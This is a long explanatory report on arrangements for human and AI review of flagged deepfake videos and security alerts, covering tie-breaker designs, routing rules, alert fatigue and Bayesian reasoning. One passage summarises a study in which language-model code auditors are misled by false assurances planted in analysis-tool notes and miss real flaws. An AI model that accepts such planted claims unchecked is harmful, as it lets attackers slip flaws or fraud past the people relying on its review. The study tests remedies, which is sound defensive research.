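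Committing to an answer first may also entrench mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 27 people doing a reasoning task called RAVEN. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%. At that rate, someone who adopts half of all opposing advice at a confidence of 2 would adopt only a quarter at a confidence of 4. Resisting advice this way would be reasonable if more confident answers were more often right, but people who judge faked faces and videos are often confident and wrong.

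If a review desk's queue contains only flagged videos, the reviewer knows that a video was flagged before opening it. To hide the flag, the bank would have to mix in unflagged videos. At the invented desk, adding one unflagged video for every flagged one would double the work and catch almost no additional fraud, since a random 585 of the 9,415 unflagged videos would contain fewer than one manipulated video on average. An option that takes less work is to tell reviewers that the video was flagged but withhold the score and the explanation until they have recorded a view. This would at least prevent the explanation from influencing what they see in the video.

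### A second person for disagreements

*Beyond AI advice*, by Berger, Analytis and colleagues, is the fullest comparison of advice with independent judgment. It uses 10 existing datasets containing 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake hotel reviews, predicting rearrest and detecting deepfake videos. In the independent arrangement, which the researchers call a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI system judge each case separately. Their verdict stands if they agree, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's verdict.

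The tie-breaker arrangement was more accurate than advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, although the intervals for four of the datasets include zero. It required a second person in roughly 22% to 49% of cases. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), but pooling gives more weight to datasets with more cases, and over half of the cases are criminal-rearrest profiles, where the advantage was 5.8 points. If each dataset counts equally, the average advantage is about 3.4 points.

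On the 54 deepfake videos, the tie-breaker beat a commit-first design by 4.6 points (1.1 to 7.8), and a second person was needed in 42% of cases. In the commit-first design, participants in the study by Groh and colleagues judged each video before seeing the detector's prediction. The least accurate third of viewers gained the most from the change, at 8.4 points. The most accurate third gained 0.9 points, which could be chance.

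The difference comes from how each arrangement resolves disagreements. People who initially disagreed with the AI adopted its answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in 47% of those where it was wrong. Tie-breakers were more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

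The researchers use signal detection theory to separate two weaknesses in how people take advice. Let *u* be the share of correct opposing advice that a person adopts and *w* the share of wrong opposing advice, and let z convert a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

discrimination = z(*u*) − z(*w*)

reluctance = −½ × (z(*u*) + z(*w*)).

With *u* = 0.34 and *w* = 0.20, discrimination is about 0.43, where 0 means no ability to tell good advice from bad. Reluctance is about 0.63, where a positive number means a general tendency to reject advice. People therefore had trouble telling good advice from bad and were also too reluctant to accept advice in general. Encouraging them to accept more advice would address only the reluctance, and would make their decisions worse if the detector were less accurate than they are.

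### When the tie-breaker beats the AI

The two accuracy formulas show how much a tie-breaker can add. Write *h* for the accuracy of a person and *a* for that of the AI, and suppose that everyone's errors are independent. Then

accuracy with advice = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) + (1 − *h*)*au*

accuracy with a tie-breaker = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*.

In each formula, the first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right, the second cases where only the person is right, and the third cases where only the AI is right. The arrangements differ only in how often they settle these disagreements correctly.

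For deepfake videos, reasonable values are *h* = 0.66 and *a* = 0.78. With the pooled rates for taking advice,

accuracy with advice = 0.515 + 0.145 × 0.80 + 0.265 × 0.34 = 72.1%

accuracy with a tie-breaker = 0.515 + 0.145 × 0.66 + 0.265 × 0.66 = 78.6%.

The person and the AI disagree in 0.145 + 0.265 = 41% of cases, close to the 42% in the actual deepfake data. The table also includes a human majority vote, in which a third person judges only if the first two disagree.

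| Arrangement | Accuracy | People needed per case |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 66% | 1 |
| One person with AI advice | 72.1% | 1 |
| Majority vote of people | 73.2% | 2.45 |
| AI alone | 78% | 0 |
| Person and AI, with a second person for disagreements | 78.6% | 1.41 |

The tie-breaker clearly improves on advice but barely improves on the AI alone. The AI's verdict is overturned only when both people oppose it. In 1,000 videos, they would correct about 96 of the AI's errors and overturn about 90 of its correct verdicts. This net gain of about six correct verdicts would require about 1,410 human judgments.

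The tie-breaker beats the AI only if two people who agree with each other are right more often than the AI is, which means

*a* < *h*² / (*h*² + (1 − *h*)²).

When people are 66% accurate, adding two of them lowers accuracy if the detector alone is more than 79.0% accurate. If the detector improved from 78% to 80%, for example, adding two people would lower accuracy from 80% to 79.5%. The limit rises to 90% when people are 75% accurate and falls to 69% when they are 60% accurate.

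Real people's errors are not independent, which lowers the limit further. A fake that fools one viewer will probably fool the next, so two people who agree are less reliable than the formula assumes. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested the arrangement on six datasets, including the same deepfake videos, using the AI threshold that suited it best. The arrangement was less accurate than the AI alone on all six. People's judgments matched one another more often than their accuracy alone would explain, and in five datasets, including the deepfakes, they matched one another more closely than they matched the AI's.

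In the same paper, the arrangement beat a three-person majority vote by 2.3 to 10.4 points while using 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. So it suits an organisation that already plans to pay for several human opinions or must have a person approve each decision. It is a poor way to improve on a detector that already outperforms its reviewers.

Having a second person break ties can also be less accurate than showing people the AI's advice when people are bad at the task. On one set of fake hotel reviews, people alone were 51% accurate and the AI was 87% accurate. Participants in that study who saw the AI's answer with a statement of its accuracy did 6 percentage points better than the tie-breaker arrangement. The second person was doing little better than guessing, while someone who trusted the AI would usually have been right.

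The choice of tie-breaker therefore matters. In the five datasets that recorded the same people with and without advice, an average performer did 9.7 points better with a tie-breaker from the top third than with AI advice, but 3.3 points worse with one from the bottom third. A bank with one excellent reviewer should probably reserve that person for contested cases.

The researchers only simulated these arrangements, by pairing judgments that people had already made. The people treated as tie-breakers therefore did not know they were breaking a tie. A real second reviewer could guess from receiving a case that a colleague and the detector disagreed, and might defer to one of them. A live trial would show whether this happens, and whether first reviewers become careless because they know a second reviewer will often see their mistakes.

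### Two clearances for a flagged video

At the invented desk, applying the full arrangement would mean having a person watch all 10,000 videos. Using a second person only for flagged videos would take far less staff time. Since the detector has already flagged these videos as manipulated, one reviewer's rejection is enough to end the case. If the first reviewer clears the video, a second reviewer decides, so the bank accepts a flagged applicant only if two people clear the video.

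Suppose each reviewer recognises 70% of manipulated videos and 80% of genuine ones, their errors are independent and, as before, a miss does as much harm as 20 false alarms.

| Policy | Reviews | False alarms | Misses | Harm, before staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone flagged | 0 | 495 | 10 | 695 |
| One reviewer judges flagged videos | 585 | 99 | 37 | 839 |
| Two reviewers must clear flagged videos | 1,008 | 178 | 18 | 540 |
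| Person and detector judge everything, second person breaks ties | 12,311 | 554 | 13 | 818 |

Requiring two reviewers to clear a video makes review worthwhile at this desk, where a single reviewer did more harm than automatic refusal. The second reviewer catches 19 of the 27 manipulated videos that the first cleared, but also refuses 79 more honest applicants. Review now does less harm than automatic refusal as long as a miss is less harmful than 39 false alarms, up from 14.7 with one reviewer. If each review counts as a tenth of a false alarm, the total harm equals about 640 false alarms, still below the 695 from automatic refusal.

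The second reviewer slightly lowers the share of correct decisions, from 98.6% to 98.0%. This fits the pooled data, in which tie-breakers did worse than advised people when the AI was wrong, as it is for 85% of the desk's flags. The drop is worth accepting only because a miss does so much harm.

The result depends on the second reviewer making different mistakes from the first. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer clears 30% of the fakes that fooled the first. If the true figure is above about 59%, the bank would do better to refuse everyone, assuming performance on genuine videos stays the same. A bank could estimate the true figure by having two people independently judge a sample of past cases where the truth is known. Giving the two reviewers different work would also help. For instance, the first could examine the video while the second checks the device and account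 history.

The last row of the table shows the risk of copying the laboratory arrangement. Most of its 554 false alarms come from videos the detector had correctly not flagged, because two reviewers will both wrongly reject 4% of genuine videos, and there are thousands of genuine videos.

Berger and colleagues point out that changing the detector's threshold can adjust this balance. At a threshold of 0 the detector flags everything, so two people must agree before an item passes. At 1 it flags nothing, so two people must agree before an item is rejected. Settings in between give intermediate mixes of misses and false alarms. A bank can therefore shift the balance towards the error it minds less, which is easier than retraining its reviewers to be more or less suspicious.

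### Which cases to send

So far, the desk has sent a reviewer every flagged case and no others. In the more general problem, which researchers call *learning to defer*, software chooses for each case whether to act on its own output or hand the case to a person. Two common approaches are to hand over the cases where the software's output is least certain, or those where a person would most reduce the expected loss.

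They can give very different answers. Let *p* be the probability that a video is manipulated, and count a false alarm as 1, a miss as 20 and a review as 0.1. For a single reviewer with the usual error rates, the expected costs are

accept without review: 20*p*

refuse without review: 1 − *p*

review: 0.1 + 0.3 × 20*p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 5.8*p*.

Review has the lowest expected cost only when *p* is between 2.1% and 10.3%. It helps most at 4.8%, the action threshold for these costs, where accepting and refusing have equal expected costs. A video with a 50% chance of being manipulated is the most uncertain case, but reviewing it has an expected cost of 3.2, compared with 0.5 for refusing it. Routing by uncertainty would therefore send reviewers videos that are better refused without review.

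Those limits require calibrated probabilities and assume that the reviewer is equally skilled at every level of *p*. But they explain why reviewing every flag went badly at the desk. The average flag has a 15.4% chance of being correct, which is above the range where one reviewer helps. The bank might do better to make live calls automatic for its strongest flags and send reviewers the weaker ones, perhaps including some videos just below the current threshold.

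*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses both cost and uncertainty to decide which network intrusion alerts to escalate. It counts a missed attack as ten times as costly as a false alarm, so its system recommends escalating any alert with a calibrated probability of at least 1/11, or about 9.1%. A safety rule also escalates alerts that the system labels highly uncertain, which are those with a probability between 45% and 55%. These alerts are already far above the 9.1% threshold, so the rule can never change a decision at these costs.

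Chowdhury and Tanvir's evaluation is a simulation on a public intrusion dataset. It represents an analyst misled by a poor confidence display as a rule that escalates only alerts scoring at least 0.7, and compares this with a rule that uses 0.5. The stricter rule will always miss at least as many attacks, regardless of the display. The simulation therefore shows the value of setting thresholds by cost, but does not test how displays affect analysts. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose a study with people to test this, but have not run it.

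### Limited time and alert fatigue

A routing rule must also stay within the number of cases that people can review. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) estimate how likely each fraud analyst is to get each case wrong. Their system then assigns the whole batch of cases to minimise the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity. It can learn from cases that only one analyst has judged, which suits banks, where few cases receive two opinions. However, the tests used synthetic nine-person teams, whose errors followed rules the researchers had written.

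Reviewers also get tired. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's accuracy as changing with the number of cases they have already handled. The router assigns each new case based on both the case itself and that running total, which it must keep between a lower and an upper limit. The same video might therefore go to a reviewer at 9 a.m. but to an automatic check at 5 p.m.

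How well this would work depends on knowing how a real reviewer's accuracy falls during a shift, and any estimate of that goes out of date. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes that most methods for routing with workload limits learn from a fixed set of past data before deployment. A router trained on last year's fakes could keep sending face-swaps to a reviewer who can no longer spot them.

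Unlike field data, a simulation can show whether blocked payments were fraudulent. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud on an instant-payment system with a limited number of analysts and records whether each payment was fraudulent, including those it blocked. A real bank never learns this about the payments it blocks, so it cannot fully check whether its routing rule still works. A simulator can reveal weaknesses in a rule before a bank tries it, but only for the kinds of fraud and analysts its designers included.

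*Alert fatigue* is the wider problem of people receiving more alerts than they can examine well. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines it in measurable terms. A centre has alert fatigue when at least one of three quantities passes a limit it has set: the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, the share of alerts that nobody decides on, and the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift.

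Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming by severity, or trusting the tool's severity score, and an attacker can exploit each of these habits. The survey cites one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts related to real attacks. A flag at the invented desk is about 1,500 times as likely to be correct as an alert at that centre, so fraud reviewers may suffer less from this kind of fatigue, though examining a video closely can take more effort than dismissing a routine alert.

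There is less direct evidence of declining accuracy than the term's popularity suggests. The study that Ndichu and colleagues cite for the decline collected analysts' impressions. Only a small subset of the 87 core studies in their survey tested a system in a working centre. Most of the rest used public datasets or simulations.

Singh and colleagues tested an assistant for investigating security alerts with simulated analysts and with people. The assistant learns from past investigations to suggest which evidence to examine, such as packet counts. The simulated analysts improved modestly, but the assistant had learned from those same analysts. In a separate study, 13 people who were not security analysts classified alerts 21% more accurately and 24% faster with its help. They saw evidence for and against each type of attack but no recommended verdict, which makes this one of the few human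 tests of such a display in security work. However, the sample was very small, and the study did not separate the effect of the display from the effect of the assistant's choice of evidence.

In the university deployment by Banstola and colleagues, the companion gathers evidence for the analysts, which reduces the effort each case needs without removing cases from the queue. This avoids the risk that a router sends a real attack past the analysts. The arrangement is still advice-first, because the analyst reads a draft verdict before deciding.

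A surge in fraud would strain any of these arrangements. If it raised the base rate at the desk to 10%, requiring two clearances would take 1,980 reviews. A team that can manage 1,000 must decide in advance how to handle the rest. Hiring more people would not help much, because at that base rate even two clearances would be better than automatic refusal only if a miss did less than 3.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. A live call for every flagged applicant is probably the better response until the surge ends.

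### Whether an AI model can be the second reviewer

A second person is expensive, so a bank may want a general-purpose AI model to break ties instead. The benefit depends on how much the model's mistakes differ from those of the detector and the first reviewer. In the deepfake example, suppose the model is also 78% accurate. If its errors were independent of both the detector's and the reviewer's, accuracy would rise from 78.6% to 83.5%. If the model always agreed with the detector, the two would always outvote the reviewer, and accuracy would be 78%, the same as the detector's.

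A second model can be expected to make some of the same mistakes as the first. In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, the same edited photographs fooled most of the systems, so a second model would have missed many of them too. Using a model as tie-breaker also removes the guarantee that a person approved the final decision, and it is not an option where the law requires a second person.

A model that reads the detector's output before judging is even less independent. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied this dependence in language models that audit code for security flaws. Each model received code with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were true, and others were false assurances that the code contained a safety check it lacked or false alarms that an existing check was missing. The study used 916 pairs of flawed and repaired functions, 11 model configurations from four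 vendors, and 16,572 audits.

False assurances reduced accuracy much more than false alarms did. Models detected up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws when given false assurances than when given true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. The deepseek-chat configuration disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. A replication on seven other models, with a hypothesis fixed in advance, found the same asymmetry on average, although both kinds of note had very little effect on one model.

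The model's inability to check claims explains only part of the difference. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. In an ordinary audit, however, the model often took an assurance as a reason to look elsewhere. The study cannot fully rule out that assurances are also harder to refute, since finding a check is easier than establishing that none exists.

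Asking the model to judge the code before seeing the notes, the equivalent of commit-first review, recovered only about 5 points of accuracy under false assurances. Telling the model to treat assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the functions used to select that instruction, but by a statistically uncertain 8 points on new ones. The most effective remedy tested was a separate call to the model that checked each claim against the code and then listed the refuted claims for the auditor. On new functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. For a second model, the gain was half as large and could have been chance.

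Auditing code is a different task from judging a video, and a model can often check claims about code against the code itself. If the pattern carries over, a model reviewing a flagged applicant would examine the flag sceptically but accept notes saying that the device check passed or the passport is authentic. A fraudster who had beaten the device check would then also benefit from the model's trust in its result. A bank using a model should therefore withhold the detector's verdict from it, have it verify each reassuring claim in a separate step, and measure on the bank's own past cases how often the model and the detector make the same mistake.

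## Reasoning from uncertain evidence to a decision

Whichever arrangement a bank chooses, each reviewer still has to get from a few uncertain signs to an action. *Structured reasoning* is a set procedure for doing so. The reviewer:

1. states the rival hypotheses
2. lists the evidence
3. judges how strongly each item separates the hypotheses
4. states a probability
5. states how solid the basis for that probability is
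6. decides what to do.

A bank might want such a procedure to improve decisions or to leave steps that somebody else can check. A procedure can do one without the other, since a reviewer can follow every step and still be wrong.

### Rival hypotheses

A reviewer who asks only whether a video is fake will tend to look for signs of fakery, and a poor recording has many flaws that look like them. A flag at the invented account-opening desk has at least three possible explanations. The video may be manipulated. It may be genuine but degraded by compression, bad light or a cheap camera. Or it may be genuine but misdescribed, as when a thief feeds real footage of the victim into the bank's app. The bank would then be opening an account for an impostor even though nobody had altered the footage.

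The right response depends on the explanation. An honest applicant with a bad camera should get a second attempt in better light, while a thief using stolen footage should have to join a live call. Studying the stolen footage more closely would not help, because it is authentic.

Forensic video examiners look for signs such as a wobbling face, blurred edges, missing facial features and overly smooth skin, according to *ProtoExplorer* (de Leeuw den Bouter, Lloret Pardo and colleagues, 2023). The value of a sign depends on how often it would appear under each hypothesis. The percentages in this table are invented. Each is the chance of finding the evidence if the hypothesis at the top of the column is true.

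| Evidence | Manipulated | Genuine but degraded | Genuine but misdescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred edges around the face | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| A virtual camera in the device data | 40% | 1% | 40% |
| The same clip on someone's public page | 1% | 1% | 30% |

On these figures, blurred edges are only 1.25 times as likely in a manipulated video as in a degraded one, although most people would call them a sign of a deepfake. The virtual camera is 40 times as likely with a manipulated video as with a degraded one. However, it doesn't help distinguish manipulated footage from stolen footage, because both kinds of fraudster have to get a prepared file into the app. To tell those two apart, the reviewer needs something like the public clip. A reviewer should therefore work out which pair of hypotheses is still unresolved before collecting more evidence.

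### Updating the odds

With only two hypotheses, manipulated and genuine, the arithmetic is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

At the desk, 1 video in 100 is manipulated, so the odds of manipulation start at 1 to 99. The detector flags 90% of manipulated videos and 5% of genuine ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90/5, or 18. Multiplying the starting odds by 18 gives 18 to 99, which is a 15.4% probability that a flagged video is manipulated.

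An independent reviewer then watches the video and judges it manipulated. The reviewer gives that verdict for 70% of manipulated videos and 20% of genuine ones, a likelihood ratio of 3.5. This raises the odds of manipulation to 63 to 99, a probability of 38.9%. If the reviewer instead judges the video genuine, the ratio is 30/80, or 0.375, and the probability falls to 6.4%.

So even when the detector and the reviewer both call a video manipulated, the video is still more likely to be genuine. Their agreement multiplies the odds of manipulation by 63, but those odds started at 99 to 1 against. If the device data also showed a virtual camera, the invented ratio of 40 would raise the probability of manipulation to about 96%. This assumes the detector scores only the picture and sound, so the device data are new evidence.

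### Counting the same evidence twice

The ratio of 3.5 applies only if the reviewer's judgment adds information to the flag. If the reviewer trusts the detector completely and calls every flagged video manipulated, genuine and fake flagged videos receive that verdict equally often, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 15.4%. A manager who multiplied the odds by 3.5 would count the flag twice and report 38.9%. The case file would show two matching verdicts whether the reviewer had assessed the video or simply followed the detector.

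Most reviewers probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a reviewer repeats the flag in half of all cases and judges independently in the other half. This reviewer rejects 85% of flagged manipulated videos and 60% of flagged genuine ones, so a rejection has a ratio of 1.4 and raises the probability of manipulation to only 20.5%. A clearance from this reviewer is as strong as evidence as one from a fully independent reviewer, because it can only come from the cases judged independently. Managers should therefore be more suspicious of a reviewer's agreement with the detector than of disagreement.

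The evidence displayed to a reviewer can lead to the same mistake. The intrusion-alert assistant tested by Singh and colleagues produces its evidence with SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among the features that influenced it. Such a breakdown can help a person check the model, but a reviewer who adds it to the model's score as a separate finding counts the same features twice.

Visual signs can also share a cause. Suppose a reviewer notices a blurred jaw, smooth skin and slightly mistimed lips, each twice as likely in a manipulated video as in a genuine one. If the signs were independent, together they would multiply the odds of manipulation by 8 and raise the probability that a flagged video is manipulated from 15.4% to 59%. If heavy compression produces all three together, they count as one sign, which only doubles the odds and raises the probability to 27%.

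*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people using a structured technique tended to rate two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency, so a warning to "watch for overlap" may not help. The reviewer could instead group signs that have a plausible common cause and count each group once. For each further item, the reviewer would then estimate how much more probable it is if there was manipulation than if there was not, *given the evidence already counted*.

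### Where the ratios come from

Estimating a likelihood ratio requires a sample of manipulated items and a sample of genuine ones. A bank has plenty of genuine videos but will have few or no confirmed fakes from a generator that criminals started using last week, so it can't know how often the detector or the reviewer would catch such fakes.

If the month's 100 manipulated videos all come from a new generator and the detector catches only 30 of them, the likelihood ratio of a flag drops from 18 to 6, and the probability that a flagged video is manipulated drops from 15.4% to 5.7%. About 1 in 135 unflagged videos is now manipulated, compared with about 1 in 940 before, and the reviewer could not tell from the screen that either probability had changed.

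The detector behind *ProtoExplorer* compares a clip with 20 genuine and 20 manipulated examples drawn from its training videos, and an examiner can inspect, replace or delete the examples. A close resemblance to a manipulated example is useful evidence about the generators that made such examples, but much less useful for generators that came later.

Small samples also make the ratio uncertain. If a sign appears in 12 of 20 known fakes and in none of 30 genuine videos, the observed ratio is infinite. But a sign present in 9.5% of all genuine videos would still be missing from a sample of 30 about one time in twenty, so the true ratio could be as low as 6.

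A bank can handle some of this uncertainty by testing whether its decision changes across a range of ratios. If the likelihood ratio of a "manipulated" verdict is between 2 and 6, the probability of manipulation is between 27% and 52%. When a miss is counted as 20 false alarms, the action threshold is 4.8%, so the bank should act across the whole range. After a clearance, the decision depends on how many manipulated videos the reviewer recognises. The usual reviewer recognises 70%, which leaves a probability of 6.4%, above the threshold. A reviewer who recognised 80% would leave 4.3%, below it. Better data on the reviewer would therefore be worth paying for to decide how to treat clearances.

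### Probability in words

Many reviewers will prefer words to numbers, and those words need fixed meanings. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, gives a widely known scale, shown here with figures from the desk.

| Term | Probability | At the desk |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | The action threshold (4.8%) |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Flagged, then cleared by a reviewer (6.4%); flagged only (15.4%) |
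| Unlikely | 20–45% | Flagged, then rejected by an independent reviewer (38.9%) |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | |
| Likely | 55–80% | |
| Very likely | 80–95% | |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Flagged, rejected, and sent through a virtual camera (96%) |

The scale helps prevent one person from using "likely" to mean 55% while another uses it to mean 90%, but it was designed for a different purpose. On this scale, a video that both the detector and an independent reviewer flag as manipulated is "unlikely" to be manipulated, because the probability is 38.9%. A colleague who read only that word might approve the applicant. The bank should still act on the video, since 38.9% is eight times the action threshold, which itself falls in the "almost no chance" band. When manipulation is rare and a miss is expensive, all the important distinctions fall in the bottom two or three bands, so a reviewer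 does better to write the number.

The directive also separates probability from *analytic confidence*, which describes how solid the basis for a judgment is. Two videos might each have a 39% probability of being manipulated. The bank derived the first figure from several hundred of its own past cases. For the second, the reviewer suspects a new generator and has guessed the ratios, so one phone call could change the figure substantially. Low confidence is therefore a reason to look for more evidence where time allows. The directive tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse "high confidence" with "high probability".

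Analytic confidence is also different from how sure a reviewer feels. In several of the experiments on faces and videos, how sure people felt was a poor guide to their accuracy. A reviewer should be able to defend a confidence level by pointing to the number of past cases, the independence of the sources and any important checks that have not been made. Intelligence services already grade sources in a similar way. Under the Admiralty code, which Karvetski and Mandel used in their experiment, a letter gives the reliability of the source and a number gives the credibility of the information. A1 means the source is completely reliable and the information completely credible, while F3 means the source's reliability cannot be judged and the information is possibly true. A victim's call to the bank's own fraud line and an anonymous tip might contain the same claim about an applicant but deserve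 very different grades.

### Seeing the evidence before the context

The order in which a reviewer sees the evidence can change how they interpret it. *GenAI Mirage* (Casu, Guarnera and colleagues, 2023) describes a murder case in which a technical consultant had to establish whether a car in surveillance footage carried a passenger. The consultant reported a face in the front seat, which Casu and colleagues think was a reflection. They showed some of the frames to 15 students who knew nothing about the case, and only two of the 165 responses identified a face with certainty.

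Knowing what he was supposed to find may have misled the consultant, but the comparison can't establish that, because the students also lacked his training and saw only the frames the researchers had chosen. An experiment by Douglass and colleagues, summarised in the same paper, provides better evidence. People who watched videos of eyewitnesses making an identification could distinguish accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones, but adding other evidence against the suspect disrupted this ability.

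The forensic remedy is *sequential unmasking*, in which an examiner analyses the trace, such as a fingerprint from a crime scene, before seeing the suspect's print or learning about the case. Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the method in 2021. As Casu and colleagues describe the extended version, the examiner starts with the raw material alone, then receives further information in an order based on its objectivity and relevance, and documents how each piece influences the decision. The UK's Forensic Science Regulator also advises laboratories to shield analysts from irrelevant information and to record the order in which analysts receive information.

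Commit-first review temporarily hides the detector's advice, whereas sequential unmasking hides the context. For example, a bank's reviewer could record their observations of the face and voice before learning that the applicant's address has appeared in an earlier fraud. The reviewer would still be told about the address afterwards, because it is real evidence. A forensic examiner may never need such information, since a court combines the findings, but a bank's reviewer often has to both examine the evidence and combine the findings.

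Blinding is compatible with the arithmetic above if different people, or the same person at different stages, judge the evidence and apply the base rate. Dror warns that regular patterns in base rates can bias examiners, but a probability that ignores the base rate is wrong. An examiner can judge how much more probable a sign is in manipulated videos than in genuine ones without knowing the base rate, because that ratio doesn't depend on how common manipulation is. The bank can then multiply the ratio by the prior odds. If the examiner has already become more sceptical because most flags are wrong, that multiplication counts the base rate twice.

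Casu and colleagues cite a survey of forensic examiners from 21 countries in which fewer than half supported blind testing. They also cite a review that found insufficient evidence that training and other measures against bias improve decisions in real life. A bank could easily try sequential unmasking, since it only changes the order of a few screens, but its benefit for people reviewing flags needs a direct test.

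### Impostor bias

A reviewer's starting odds can also be wrong. Casu and colleagues coined the term *impostor bias* for a readiness to doubt any recording, whatever its quality or context, because AI could have made it.

Such a reviewer starts with odds that are too high. Someone who assumes that half of all identity videos are manipulated will read a flag with a likelihood ratio of 18 as a 95% probability of manipulation, when the true figure for the desk is 15.4%. The error in this example comes from the starting assumption, not from the detector or the reviewer's ability to spot details.

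Casu and colleagues call the bias hypothetical, with no empirical basis yet. Some evidence suggests the opposite bias. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic legal evidence, cites a large cross-country study by Frank and colleagues in which people consistently rated AI-generated images, audio and text as more likely to be human-made. The crowd workers who judged altered videos also missed fakes more often than they rejected genuine clips.

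The intelligence analysts in the study by Kamali and colleagues are a possible exception, since they doubted many real photographs. But they knew they were looking for fakes, so their suspicion was reasonable. To test for the bias, researchers would have to show people genuine recordings in ordinary work, where fakes are rare, and compare those who had recently heard about deepfakes with those who had not.

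Casu and colleagues also define the bias too broadly, because they include doubt about AI-generated media that looks perfectly real, even though that doubt is correct. Doubt causes an error only when the recording is genuine, and it is excessive only if it exceeds what the base rate and the evidence justify. Caution is also distinct from belief. A reviewer who asks for a live call at a probability of 6% may believe the applicant is probably honest and still be right to ask.

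The main proposed remedy is better detection software. This could help a reviewer who distrusts every video, but only if the detector gives few false alarms, since each one would reinforce that distrust. Telling reviewers how many of the month's videos proved to be manipulated would more directly correct their mistaken initial estimate of how common manipulation is.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

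Intelligence agencies have taught a structured technique for weighing hypotheses for decades. Richards Heuer, an analyst at the CIA, devised *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH) to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Analysts who use it:

- write the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side
- work along each row, rating how consistent that item is with every hypothesis
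- remove items that fit all the hypotheses equally well
- add up only the *inconsistent* ratings, and treat the hypothesis with the fewest as the most likely
- check how far the conclusion depends on doubtful assumptions, and note what future evidence would change it.

Some of this is sensible. A reviewer who has to fill in a column for "genuine but degraded" can't forget that possibility, and one who works along the rows will easily see that blurred edges fit two of the columns.

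ACH's scoring is harder to defend. When the detector flags a video and an independent reviewer judges it manipulated, both findings are consistent with "manipulated" and inconsistent with "genuine", since the detector flags only 5% of genuine videos and the reviewer misjudges only 20% of genuine videos. ACH therefore ranks manipulation first, with no marks against it and two against "genuine", but the true probability of manipulation is 38.9%. Adding a row for the base rate would not reliably fix this, because that row would count for one or two marks, like any other, even though the base rate shifts the odds by 99 to 1.

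Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) make the general version of this criticism in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. ACH gives no guidance on prior probabilities, so it can rank hypotheses wrongly when some start out much more likely than others. They also object that ACH discards supporting evidence and never defines "consistent". One analyst may rate how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, while another rates how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence. At the desk, these two probabilities are 90% and 15.4% for the same flag.

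### Trials of the technique

Early tests of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) had mixed results. In a 2000 paper, Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that it offered a significant advantage (Federation of American Scientists, 2006). *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) also tested ACH. According to Dhami and colleagues, who describe the version published in 2008, ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people without analytic experience. That experiment had only 24 participants.

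Dhami and colleagues ran a larger trial with 50 analysts in training at a UK intelligence organisation. They randomly assigned half of the analysts to a half-day course in ACH and told that half to use it. All the analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew what share of the population each tribe made up (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. Bayes' theorem gives a 46% chance that the man belonged to the third tribe, the Conda, and a 31% chance that he belonged to the largest, if the characteristics are treated as independent.

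| What analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 92% | 68% |
| Considered how well items separated the hypotheses | 80% | 32% |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 60% | 4% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier judgments | 64% | 100% of the 16 who could be assessed |
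| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |

ACH made analysts more thorough but not noticeably more accurate. The base rates may be part of the reason. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population shows that the 12 characteristics alone favoured the Conda and the smallest tribe about equally. An analyst who ignored the population figures would therefore have rated the two about equally likely, although the Conda had a 46% chance of being correct and the smallest tribe 8%. The same omission causes larger errors at a review desk where 99% of videos are genuine.

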